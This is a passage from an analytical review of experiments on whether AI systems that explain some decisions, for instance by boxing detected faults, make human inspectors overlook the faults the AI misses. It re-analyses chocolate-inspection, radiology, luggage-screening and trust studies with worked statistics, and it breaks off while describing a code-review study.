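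The time limit's effect on the difference between the two systems is less clear. It may have hidden some of the harm, because people using the verdict-only system couldn't benefit from searching longer. But dropping the trials that ran over could also have exaggerated the harm, because someone who misses the fault and gives up after four seconds is counted as making an error, while someone who searches for five seconds without finding it is not.

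Müller and colleagues don't report how many of the dropped trials came from each block, and the split could affect the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that 8% of the AI misses ran over with the verdict-only system and 2% with the explaining one. Counting those as omission errors would make the rates 47.7% and 51.9%, a difference of 4.2 points instead of 7.8.

### How much harm could the experiment have missed?

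A confidence interval shows how large an effect could still be when a result is not significant. Müller and colleagues don't report one, but their *p* value limits how narrow it can be.

For AI misses in Experiment 2, they report that *p* was above 0.09. With 30 people who each used both systems, the comparison has 29 degrees of freedom, and a *p* value of 0.09 corresponds to a *t* value of 1.754. The *t* value is the difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one sample of people to the next. As *p* was above 0.09, *t* was below 1.754, and so

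standard error > 7.8 / 1.754 ≈ 4.45 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 2.045 standard errors in each direction:

7.8 ± 2.045 × 4.45 = −1.3 to 16.9

The true interval is at least this wide. Altman and Bland (2011) likewise warn in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value* that when authors report a result only as "P>0.05", an interval calculated as if *p* were exactly 0.05 will be too narrow.

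The calculation assumes that the *p* value comes from an ordinary paired comparison, that the differences between people were roughly normally distributed, and that no correction for multiple tests had raised the *p* value. If one had, the interval could be narrower. The phrase "all ps > .09" covers AI misses, correct rejections and false alarms together, so the *p* value for AI misses alone could be well above 0.09.

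The standard deviations offer a second route. They were 20.7 points with the verdict-only system and 20.0 with the explaining one. If a person's error rate with one system said nothing about their rate with the other, the standard error would be

√[(20.7² + 20.0²) / 30] ≈ 5.3 points

and the interval would run from about −3 to +19. In practice, people who overlook many faults with one system probably overlook many with the other too, which makes the standard error smaller. The true interval is therefore likely to lie between these two versions.

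Experiment 2 makes it unlikely that the ability to explain did as much harm when the AI missed a fault as misplaced boxes did (24.8 points). A large benefit is also unlikely, which is some evidence against the idea that people used the effort they saved on boxed faults to search the unmarked moulds. But the ability to explain could still have increased overlooked faults by 10 or even 15 points, which would matter a great deal in most inspection jobs. The observed increase, if real, would mean that people overlooked one more fault for every 13 that the AI missed.

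Experiment 1 adds a little evidence. Averaging its rise of 2.6 points with the 7.8-point rise gives 5.2 points, with an interval of about −2 to +13 if we again treat the two error rates as unrelated. Averaging is questionable because the faults in the first experiment were much easier to spot. Errors rose in both experiments, but we can't be confident from either one that the true effect is above zero.

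### Less sensitive, or stricter?

The figures below are calculated from the group averages for absent-signal trials in Experiment 2, using the usual signal detection formulas. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives these formulas and several variants.

| | Fault reported on AI misses | Fault reported on correct rejections | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
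| Verdict-only system | 56.9% | 2.8% | 2.09 | 0.87 |
| Explaining system | 49.1% | 2.2% | 1.99 | 1.02 |

At face value, people could tell faulty moulds from intact ones almost as well with the explaining system (*d*′ fell by about 0.1) but wanted more evidence before reporting a fault (*c* rose by 0.15). In the group averages for Experiment 1, *c* rose by the same amount, from 0.67 to 0.82, while *d*′ rose slightly, from 2.80 to 2.94. This could mean that inspectors became stricter about reporting faults without searching any worse.

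These numbers are only an illustration, because converting average error rates does not give the same answer as converting each person's rates and then averaging. A more serious problem is that commission errors are so rare that a few key presses determine the result. With 35 correct rejections per person in each block, the fall from 2.8% to 2.2% amounts to about six errors among all 30 people. If the rate had been 2.5% with both systems, *d*′ would have fallen by 0.2 and *c* would have risen by 0.1, which looks more like a less thorough search.

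A few people probably made most of these errors. With the verdict-only system, commission errors averaged 2.8 points with a standard deviation of 10.4, as would happen if one participant called more than half of the intact moulds faulty and almost everybody else got them right. The calculation therefore can't distinguish a poorer search from a stricter standard.

### Was it overreliance?

Müller and colleagues conclude that overreliance did not appear to be a problem. They accept that the faster "okay" on intact moulds could be a sign of high trust, but point out that the effect was small and that people still searched intact moulds for longer than they searched in most other conditions. They also argue that if people had blindly accepted the verdict when there was no box, they would have overlooked more of the faults that the AI missed.

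The first reason is only partly convincing. People always search longest when there is nothing to find, because no discovery ends the search. The relevant comparison is with the same moulds in the verdict-only block, and the search was shorter than it was there. It is fair to point out that the effect was small in Experiment 1, but the time limit in Experiment 2 may have made the effect look smaller than it was.

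The second rules out blind acceptance. Somebody who never questioned an "okay" would overlook every fault that the AI missed, but participants found about half of them even in the harder experiment. People can still rely on a system too much if they search for slightly less time or apply a slightly stricter standard for calling something a fault. Either would modestly increase omission errors, and the experiments were too small to exclude an increase of that size.

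The participants had good reason to keep searching, because so many of the "okay" verdicts were wrong. Müller and colleagues doubt that a factory should spend much effort finding the one bar in several hundred that an AI has missed. That may be sensible for a chocolate factory where faults are rare, but it doesn't apply to the participants' task.

### False alarms and the halo

A halo should have led people to accept more false alarms with the explaining system. Acceptance went from 7.9% to 8.1% in Experiment 1 and from 9.5% to 6.7% in Experiment 2, and neither change was significant. Assuming, as above, that people's error rates with the two systems were unrelated, the interval for the change in Experiment 2 runs from about −10 to +5 percentage points. A large halo would have raised acceptance by more than 5 points, unless something else cancelled it out.

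People accepted few false alarms with either system. In the verdict-only block of Experiment 2, they reported a fault on 2.8% of intact moulds after an "okay" and on 9.5% after a "faulty", so a wrong verdict changed their answer in about 7% of cases. Most people who looked and saw no fault seem to have trusted their own eyes, so a modest increase in their trust in the AI may well have made little difference.

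The box also showed people where to look. During false alarms in Experiment 2, they spent 2.1 seconds on the rest of the mould with boxes and 3.9 seconds without. With boxes, they also answered a second sooner and no less accurately, so seeing an intact bar in the box may have cancelled out any extra trust in the AI's verdict.

The trials with misplaced highlights are harder to reconcile with a halo effect. The system's verdict on those trials was correct, so anyone who trusted it would always have correctly answered "faulty". But participants in Experiment 2 rejected the correct verdict more than half of the time when the highlights were boxes. Müller and colleagues found no sign that any participant trusted the system blindly on these trials, though a few cut their search very short and others searched at length.

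They suggest that participants may not have realised that a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. They compare the task with one in which an AI reports a dog in a photograph but highlights the grass. Nobody would conclude that there is no dog, because the dog is easy to see. In the chocolate task, checking the verdict meant searching up to 81 bars, so people may have checked only the bar the AI pointed to.

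Such people trust the box more than the verdict. They treat the box as a full account of what the system has found, so when the boxed bar is intact, they conclude that the system has found nothing. They would also be inclined to take a missing box as a sign that there is nothing to find, which is reassurance rather than a halo. This is a guess, because participants in the chocolate experiments were not asked what they believed about the boxes, but it would explain why the same people rejected so many correct alarms and still passed intact moulds a little sooner.

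## Do other comparisons find the same?

Few experiments have compared a system that marks locations with one that gives only a verdict, as Müller and colleagues point out. Many of these experiments report only a single score, which combines the cases the AI missed with all the others. One radiology experiment counted the AI's misses separately and found the opposite of the chocolate experiments. Radiologists overlooked fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when the AI drew boxes around its other findings.

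### Four cancers that the AI called normal

Bernstein and colleagues asked six radiologists, with one to 14 years' experience, to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions. The sessions were at least a month apart, and nearly four months on average. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer, always as a single growth. For each X-ray, the radiologists said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded one radiologist who suspected that the experiment was about the radiologists' own behaviour, so the results come from five people.

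The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in a corner of the film, and the experimenter read this verdict aloud over a video link. One of the researchers had chosen all the verdicts and used the same ones in all three sessions, but the radiologists believed a different AI program produced them each time. The researcher labelled four of the 45 cancers "Normal" and eight of the 45 healthy films "Abnormal". The radiologists were told only that each program scored above 0.85 on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

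In two of these sessions, the AI gave only a verdict. The experimenter said in one that the verdict would stay in the patient's file and in the other that the company would delete it, because the researchers also wanted to know whether a permanent record makes radiologists less willing to disagree. In the last session, the verdicts stayed in the file and the AI also boxed the suspicious region whenever its verdict was "Abnormal". The effect of the boxes is therefore the difference between the two sessions in which the verdicts stayed in the file. In both of those sessions, the AI showed "Normal" and no box for the four abnormalities it missed.

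| Session | Cancers overlooked when the AI said "Normal" (95% interval) | Healthy films correctly passed when the AI said "Normal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same films) | 2.7% (0.4 to 16.0) | 77.3% |
| Verdict only, kept in the file | 33.0% (21.5 to 46.9) | 89.7% |
| Verdict only, deleted | 26.7% (17.7 to 38.1) | 90.7% |
| Verdict and boxes, kept in the file | 20.7% (9.4 to 39.6) | 90.7% |

The harm from an explaining system, compared with no aid, splits into a part due to the verdict and a part due to the boxes:

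(20.7 − 2.7) = (33.0 − 2.7) + (20.7 − 33.0)

18.0 = 30.3 − 12.3

A false "Normal" did a lot of harm, but the harm was about two-fifths smaller in the sessions that showed boxes on other films, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.04).

With boxes, the radiologists caught more cancers without sending more healthy people for scans. They seem to have become better at telling cancers from healthy films, and not just readier to call films suspicious. For films that the AI called "Normal", the pooled percentages give a *d*′ (how well they told the two apart) of about 1.7 without boxes and 2.1 with them, while *c* (how reluctant they were to call a film suspicious) fell from 0.41 to 0.25.

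The confidence ratings, which Bernstein and colleagues give in a supplement, show no sign of reassurance either. On the four AI misses, average confidence was 4.4 both with and without boxes. On healthy films that the AI had called "Normal", it was 4.7 with boxes and 4.6 without. The radiologists accepted slightly fewer false alarms with boxes (80.5%) than without (86.0%), whereas a halo should have made them accept more, though the difference could be chance. Bernstein and colleagues don't report reading times, so we can't tell whether the radiologists passed healthy films sooner with boxes, as the chocolate inspectors did with intact moulds.

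### Did the boxes save effort?

Bernstein and colleagues had predicted that boxes would reduce radiologists' errors on films where the AI missed something. Their explanation is that boxes save radiologists effort, which leaves them more attention for the films the AI calls "Normal" and may make them readier to contradict it. They also mention fatigue. Having boxes on 49 of the 90 films might have kept the radiologists fresher for the other 41.

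They didn't measure effort or fatigue, so this is a guess, but it could be tested. If fatigue is the reason, boxes should help more towards the end of a session than at the start. If the effort saved on one film helps with the next, radiologists should catch more AI misses just after a run of boxed films. Four AI misses per session are too few for either test.

The chocolate inspectors also saved effort, up to two seconds on each correctly boxed mould, but they did not catch more of the defects that the AI missed. The five-second limit may be one reason, since it left them little time to put the saved effort into a longer search. Bernstein and colleagues mention no time limit.

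Only 4 of their AI's 41 "Normal" verdicts were wrong, or about one in ten, compared with three in ten "okay" verdicts in the chocolate experiments. If anything, that should have made its verdicts more reassuring. However, the radiologists both saw and heard the word "Normal", so a missing box may not have added much reassurance.

### Twenty readings per session

Five radiologists each read the four cancers that the AI missed, giving 20 readings per session. The published percentages are not multiples of five, as raw percentages from 20 readings would be, so they must be estimates from the researchers' statistical model. They correspond to overlooking a cancer in about seven readings without boxes and four with them. In the case most favourable to boxes, three readings changed from a miss to a catch and none changed the other way. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction,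 all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The *p* value of 0.04 therefore depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

A rough confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. If all the readings were independent, the interval for the effect of the boxes would run from 40 percentage points fewer omission errors to 15 points more. The real interval should be somewhat narrower, because the same people read the same films in both sessions, but probably still wide. The rise of 7.8 points in the second chocolate experiment is well inside it, so the two experiments don't really contradict each other.

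The order of the sessions is a more basic problem. The researchers always put the box session last so that the boxes wouldn't give away where the growths were. By then the radiologists had read every film three times. They had probably forgotten most of the films, but they might have got better at reading this set, in which lung cancer was the only disease. They had also disagreed with two supposedly different programs about most of these cancers, and may have come to trust a program's verdicts less.

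Practice should arguably have helped with healthy films too, but the radiologists did no better on those in the last session than in the two before it. This makes practice a less obvious explanation but doesn't rule it out. Three of the five radiologists did the two verdict-only sessions in one order and two did them in the other, so it would help to see those results split by order. If omission errors were already falling from the second session to the third, the boxes would explain less of the improvement.

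The 2.7% omission rate without AI is probably too low. The researchers chose the AI misses after the first session, from films that the radiologists had read well in that session. Some of that success was probably luck that would not have been repeated. In the same session, the radiologists overlooked 11.7% of the other 41 cancers, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen small or subtle cancers as the AI misses. With a baseline of 11.7%, the verdict alone would have raised the omission rate by 21 percentage points instead of 30.

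Bernstein and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from this choice of films. They argue that the experiment probably understates the harm, because radiologists are harder to mislead about films they read well. Both effects could be present, but neither biases the comparison between boxes and no boxes, because the researchers chose the films before either session.

All six radiologists co-authored the paper. This matters less because the researchers hid the study's purpose from them until the end and excluded the one who became suspicious. A bigger concern is that five radiologists at one site are a very narrow basis for a general claim about how people respond to boxes.

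### Circles and borders on luggage

In her doctoral thesis, Goh also compared direct and indirect cues in simulated airport screening. Some people had an aid that drew a green circle around a suspicious object (a direct cue), and others had one that drew a green border around the whole image (an indirect cue). Each aid came in a more reliable and a less reliable version. The circle's reliability affected how well people did, but the border's reliability made little difference. Goh concluded that people's reliance on the aid was closer to optimal with the circle.

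Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan published a conference paper on the same comparison in 2005. Müller and colleagues cite it as evidence that cueing harms performance when the system misses a target, and report that this harm was similar to the harm from misplaced highlights. They don't give its size or specify whether people with circles missed more targets than people with borders, or only more than people with no aid. If the comparison was with no aid, the harm might come entirely from the missing alarm, as most of it apparently did among the radiologists. The conference paper is only weak evidence that a system's ability to mark targets makes people miss more.

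Another result in Goh's thesis suggests why marks might reduce omission errors. When the aid was no longer available after the first session, people who had used it did better than people who had always worked alone, and those who had used the more reliable circle benefited most. People with circles had spent longer looking at the targets, which Goh thinks may have helped them recognise targets later.

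An AI miss is similar on a smaller scale, since the person has to find a target without help. If circles teach people what weapons look like, people may find more of the weapons that the AI misses, regardless of what they think of the AI or how tired they are. Experienced radiologists probably have little to learn about lung cancer from 41 correctly boxed films, so learning is an unlikely explanation for their result. But among students, who make up many of the samples in this field, learning could hide a reassurance effect.

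### Why overall scores don't settle it

*Automation in visual inspection tasks* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger experiment on luggage screening, with 140 participants. Twenty of them had no aid. The others used a system of either high or low reliability, which gave them direct cues, indirect cues or a free choice of direct, indirect or no cues. Direct cues clearly improved detection and response time. Having a choice brought no benefit, because people used the kind of support they preferred.

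Screeners can have an overall advantage of this kind and still do much worse on the weapons the AI misses. Suppose an AI detects 90 of 100 weapons. When it gives only a verdict, screeners overlook 30% of the weapons it detects and 45% of those it misses, or 31.5 in total. When it also marks the weapons it detects, they overlook 5% of those but 65% of the ones it misses, or 11 in total. The marks cut the number of overlooked weapons by almost two-thirds, but screeners overlook two more of the ten weapons that only they could have caught.

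Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, compared similar aids with 60 people who looked for a knife in X-rays of bags. One aid cued a location and the other gave a "stop" or "pass" recommendation. When the aids were 90% reliable, both improved sensitivity (*d*′), and the location cue improved it more. At 60% reliability, the benefit disappeared. Liechty also describes a 2006 experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues in which location cues again led to higher sensitivity than text recommendations. Both experiments measured sensitivity across all trials, not separately for those where the AI missed the target.

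Liechty's method could be useful for studying AI misses, though. Each bag appeared for a fixed time, between a quarter of a second and three seconds, and she fitted a curve to how accuracy grew with time:

accuracy after time *t* = *A*(1 − e^(−(*t* − *I*)/*R*)), for *t* > *I*

*A* is the best accuracy people would reach with unlimited time, *I* is the time they need to do better than chance, and *R* is how slowly they improve after that. The reliable location cue raised *A* compared with working alone but did not significantly change *I* + *R*, her measure of processing time.

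Fitting the curve separately to AI misses could show whether an AI's ability to explain its decisions makes people search less efficiently or lowers the best accuracy they can reach. But it would be a poor way to detect earlier stopping, the main effect the chocolate experiments found, because people gain little by giving up early when the computer sets how long each image stays on the screen.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) describes a more recent experiment and also reports *d*′ for all trials together. The 18 participants searched subway baggage with a system that put a red rectangle around anything it detected. Zhou varied the wording of the alarms and the system's reliability, but every group saw rectangles, so the experiment had no verdict-only system for comparison.

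The interviews afterwards are more relevant. People whose system was 70% reliable said they felt compelled to check every "safe" image carefully, while people whose system was 90% reliable said they were willing to follow its advice. This difference was reasonable, because under Zhou's settings about one in six "safe" verdicts was wrong in the 70% group and about one in 22 in the 90% group. Both groups saw the same kind of rectangle, so the system's accuracy, which Zhou had told them at the start, seems to have mattered more than its ability to point to what it found. But each group had only six people, and what people say about their vigilance may differ from what they do.

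### Heatmaps on medical images

Several medical experiments have the same limitation. In the chest X-ray part of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, radiologists judged 50 images with an AI that gave only a verdict or one that also explained its decisions. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% without explanations and 83.8% with them. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased images, so the gain must have come from the healthy ones, with specificity rising from about 68% to 77%. The equal detection rates could mean that explanations made no difference on diseased images, or that they helped when the AI was right and did harm when it missed something.

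The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. Their diagnostic accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI and 88.5% when the AI also showed saliency maps (heatmaps of the areas that influenced its decision). Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of an explanation, 31% were for the worse. This is a reason to worry about explanations that people see, but the experiment didn't test how people behave when there is no explanation. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, the advice was correct, so there were no AI misses to study.

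Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments on saliency maps. When people had to judge the image itself, as inspectors do, the maps usually helped only if the AI was right. This is mild evidence against the idea that explanations generally help by saving people effort, since saved effort should also help when the AI is wrong. But the cases where the AI was wrong include every kind of error, not just missed targets, and an AI can produce a saliency map for any prediction, so in many of these experiments it may have marked every image. The review also excluded experiments with simulated AI, which can control exactly which targets the system misses.

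### An unmarked fault beside a marked one

In another experiment with chocolate moulds (Müller, Mangold and colleagues, 2023), a mould could have several faults, and the AI sometimes highlighted only some of them. Müller and colleagues report that a small subset of participants stopped looking for further faults once the AI had highlighted one. A project description on the website of DFG, the German research funder, contains the similar hypothesis that people will rely too much on explanations when there are faults besides the highlighted one.

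This resembles reassurance, but it could have causes that are absent when the system marks nothing. The mark on the screen may draw attention away from the other fault. The inspector has also already found one fault, and people often miss a second target after finding a first, even without any aid. If one fault is enough to discard a mould, there is also no reason to look for another.

The finding that only a few people changed their strategy is still useful, because a few people can account for a rise in the average. If five of the 30 participants in the second chocolate experiment had overlooked 40 percentage points more of the AI's misses with the explaining system, and the other 25 had not changed, the average would have risen by 6.7 points. That is close to the 7.8 that Müller and colleagues observed. But the standard deviation between participants should also have grown, from about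 21 points to about 25, and it was 20 with the explaining system. With 30 people this is weak evidence, but it favours a small change in many people, or no real change, over a large change in a few.

The table shows how omission errors on AI misses changed with a system that explains its decisions, compared with one that gives only verdicts. A dash means no figure is available.

| Study | People | Task | AI misses per person | Direction of effect |
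|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 30, mostly students | Chocolate moulds, six kinds of fault | 9 with each system | 2.6 points more errors, not significant |
| Müller and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 30, mostly students | Chocolate moulds, fractures only | 15 with each system | 7.8 points more errors, not significant |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 5 radiologists | Chest X-rays | 4 in each session | 12.3 points fewer errors, *p* = 0.04 |
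| Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan | – | Luggage X-rays | – | More errors, but perhaps only compared with no aid |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues | 140 | Luggage X-rays | – | Unknown; marks better overall |
| Liechty | 60 | Luggage X-rays | – | Unknown; marks better overall at 90% reliability |
| *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* | Radiologists | Chest X-rays | – | Unknown; same overall detection rate |
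| Zhou | 18 graduate students | Subway baggage X-rays | 3 to 9 per 100 images | No verdict-only system to compare |

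## Does explaining some decisions raise trust in the rest?

A halo can make people less vigilant when a system marks nothing only if their trust spreads from the decisions the system explains to those it doesn't. In the chocolate experiments, people accepted no more false alarms from the explaining system than from the one that gave only verdicts, which gives the halo account little support.

Studies often find that explanations raise trust. The ones described below measured trust in explained decisions or in the system as a whole, not in the unexplained decisions of a system that explains others. A rating of the whole system is a poor substitute, because someone who has seen ten well-explained decisions may rate the system highly because of them and still carefully check an eleventh that comes without an explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, notes that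 users can trust a model independently of whether they trust its individual predictions.

### Agreement with advice that comes with reasons

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 online participants act as hiring managers. In each of 40 rounds, participants decided whether to hire a candidate, saw a language model's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. The other two groups also saw the model's reasoning, one in a brief version and the other in an extensive one.

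In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI had the same two ratings for each candidate, education and experience. In the last 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
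| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When participants knew something important that the AI did not, seeing its reasoning cut their disagreements with it by a little under a fifth. The extra information also improved their accuracy less than it did without the reasoning. This is probably partly because they started from a higher level, since seeing the reasoning had made them slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds.

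All of this agreement was with explained advice. The group that saw no reasoning also knew that the AI reasoned before it answered, so the experiment shows the effect of reading the reasons, not the effect of knowing that they exist. A small change would let it test whether explaining some advice raises trust in the rest. The researchers could hide the reasoning for every fourth candidate and compare agreement on those candidates with agreement in the group that never sees any reasoning.

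Written explanations can also raise trust ratings. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts or heatmaps of what had influenced an AI's predictions. Participants saw each picture once alone and once with a language model's written explanation of it. With the explanation, average trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale, and average understanding from 3.61 to 3.96.

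The trust question was about the model's prediction, so it also measured trust in an explained case. Both conditions included some kind of explanation, since even the charts alone showed what the predictions depended on. The text added beside a heatmap of a circuit board also gave participants a reason to trust the system regardless of the explanation, because it included the claim that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

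### Equally accurate, but rated more reliable

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying trust in a whole system. In the study, 34 people with programming experience decided whether to accept or reject nine proposed changes to Python code. An AI recommended a decision on each change.

Every participant used three versions of the system, each for three changes. The first version gave only the recommendation. The second added a list of comments on the code. The third also highlighted the lines the comments referred to and showed a detailed explanation when the participant pointed at a highlight. After each version, participants rated it on seven statements about trust.

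| | Recommendation only | With comments | With comments and detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement with the AI | 67% | 89% | 77% |
| Time per change | 164 s | 148 s | 166 s |

The recommendations were equally accurate in all three versions because they always matched the software project's actual decisions. Yet participants' agreement that the system is very reliable and can be counted on to be correct all the time differed significantly between versions, and was highest with detailed explanations. A halo effect, in which explaining some decisions raises trust in the rest, would begin with a belief like this. But each version explained either all of its decisions or none of them, so participants never rated an unexplained decision from a system that usually explains its decisions.

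Participants trusted the AI most when it gave detailed explanations, but agreed with it most when it gave comments alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gives people more to object to, and all the participants who expressed doubts about the AI's reasoning had used the most detailed version. The evidence that explanations keep people alert in this way is weak. The fall in agreement from 89% to 77% was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An error in the shuffling also paired some code changes with some versions too often, so the code changes themselves may have caused part of the difference.

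Even if the fall is real, it did not help anyone. The AI was always right, so every disagreement with it counted as a mistake. Participants made 11 mistakes in 102 decisions with comments alone and 23 with the detailed explanations. An experiment would have to include wrong recommendations to show whether the extra scrutiny catches errors.

Explanations can also lower people's opinion of a whole system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. So people generalise from explanations to the whole system, but what they conclude depends on how good the explanations look.

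Testing whether explanations raise trust in unexplained decisions requires a system that explains only some of its decisions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes one that gives explanations when the user's trust is low. Its hypotheses are that this will stop people from rejecting good advice and lead to more accurate decisions than explaining everything. But the system leaves decisions unexplained when people already trust it, so high trust in those decisions would not show that the explanations had caused it.

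### Is any explanation enough?

Explanations might raise trust because of what they contain or simply because they are there. Researchers can separate these two effects by using placebic explanations, which are worded like reasons but contain no useful information.

The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. If she said "because I have to make copies", a reason that applies to anyone using a photocopier, 93% agreed.

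In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied this to a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw placebic ones, for example that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

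On nearly all the questions about trust, which covered the app and its recommendations in general, the median answer was higher in both groups with explanations than in the group without. The placebic explanations did about as well as the real ones. Four of the ten people in each group with explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

With ten people per group, a difference of none to four is weak evidence (*p* = 0.09 in an exact test). The placebic explanations also weren't entirely empty, since one included a promise that people would reach "the best result with the recommendation". All four people who chose the salad in the placebic group said they had wanted the best possible result, so they may have been responding to that promise.

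Still, the idea fits with Chen and colleagues' finding that brief reasoning raised agreement about as much as extensive reasoning did. If the mere presence of an explanation is enough, it is more plausible that people would also trust decisions whose reasons they can't inspect. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) makes a similar theoretical argument. If a language model gains people's trust with easy explanations now, they may ask it for fewer later.

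Placebic explanations would be particularly useful in a task like the chocolate inspection. When the system reports "faulty", it could add that the mould meets its criteria for a fault, without drawing a box. Because this would not help anyone find the fault, it would rule out pace carry-over and saved effort as causes. If people still passed intact moulds sooner than people with a verdict-only system, the likely cause would be the presence of explanations. If they did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because people might have noticed that the explanations were useless and thought less of the system, as participants did in the experiment by Nourani and colleagues.

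### When a bad explanation spoils good advice

The "XAI halo effect" that Cabitza and colleagues describe also starts from bad explanations. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence, along with answers and explanations from a simulated ChatGPT. Thirteen of the answers were correct, seven with a good explanation and six with a misleading one. The other six answers were wrong and had misleading explanations.

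In one puzzle, for example, the simulated AI correctly picked "flowers" as the word that didn't belong. But it gave the wrong reason, saying that the other words were colours when they were all names of flowers.

Students solved significantly fewer puzzles when a correct answer came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one. A random student's score on the well-explained puzzles would be higher than a random student's score on the badly explained ones about 79% of the time. The two sets contained different puzzles, but the researchers report that the badly explained ones were if anything easier.

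The students were about as confident in their final answers in both cases. Cabitza and colleagues take this to mean that the students hadn't realised the explanations were misleading. But they also define the effect as people becoming wary of the advice and discarding it, and it is hard to see how someone becomes wary of an explanation without noticing anything wrong with it. The students rated confidence in their own answers, not in the AI, so a student could have noticed that the explanation was misleading, rejected the AI's answer and been confident in a different one. Because the misleading explanations supported the correct answers, anyone who had gone along with the AI would have been right.

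Unlike the halo that Müller and colleagues describe, this effect lowers trust, and it does so for the decision being explained rather than for other decisions. In both effects, people's opinion of the explanation affects whether they think the system is right. The closest parallel in the chocolate task is a misplaced highlight, where people often rejected a correct "faulty" verdict because the box surrounded an intact bar.

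If a bad explanation also made people doubt the system's next decisions, occasional mistakes could counteract the reassuring halo and keep people searching. Such doubts don't seem to last long. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that people's trust depended mainly on the current explanation, with almost no carryover from the previous task. The effect of good explanations may be just as brief, which would weaken the halo account. But when a mark is missing, there is no current explanation to judge, and people may have only their general opinion of the system to go on.

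Cabitza and colleagues recommend that a system give no explanation when it isn't confident in its advice. A missing explanation would then be a sign of doubt, whereas a missing box in the chocolate task suggests that all is well. People who understood the rule would have a reason to check the unexplained cases more carefully.

### Reading the reasons instead of checking

Trust matters here mainly because it might make people check less. Two recent studies looked at what people actually used when making a decision.

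*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that suggests changes to hospital shift plans. The 16 participants were nurses, 12 of whom planned shifts as ward managers or assistant managers. Each wore eye-tracking glasses while accepting or declining six suggestions without explanations and six with a short reason, such as that the change would reduce overstaffing.

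With explanations, participants spent a median of 64% of their looking time on the shift plan, down from 71%, and 24% on the suggestions, up from 19%. They accepted about as many suggestions with explanations (4.5 of six) as without (4.4), and their ratings of trust and confidence didn't change significantly. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced independent checking and served as a "reassurance cue".

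The eye tracking supports this less strongly than it seems to, because explanations take time to read. On average, participants looked at the plan for 124 seconds without explanations and 104 seconds with them. Their total time on the suggestions and a list of broken scheduling rules rose from 39 to 58 seconds. The plan's share of the total therefore fell from 76% to 64%. If participants had still spent 124 seconds on the plan, the extra time elsewhere would have lowered its share to 68%, which is about two-thirds of the change. The researchers found no reliable change in the absolute times.

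Some planners may well have checked less, since the average time spent on the shift plan fell by 20 seconds. The study didn't measure missed errors, so whether this did any harm is unknown. Although the suggestions in the study were explained, the shift plan is where a planner would notice a problem the AI hadn't mentioned, so spending less time on it could matter for those problems too.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, reports that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to use its explanations in their decisions (*r* = 0.26) and less likely to use the underlying evidence (*r* = −0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Greater trust in the system as a whole therefore goes with less checking, at least where explanations are available. However, the correlations are fairly weak, and because they come from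 comparing different people, they don't show that raising one person's trust would make that person check less.

### Code that the AI reviewer did not flag

An AI that reviews a document or a program usually comments on only some passages. An uncommented line of code, like an unmarked mould, looks the same whether or not the system explains the problems it flags.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues inserted problems into short programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of them. Developers reviewed one program unaided, one with a review by ChatGPT and one with a supposedly automated review that listed every inserted problem.

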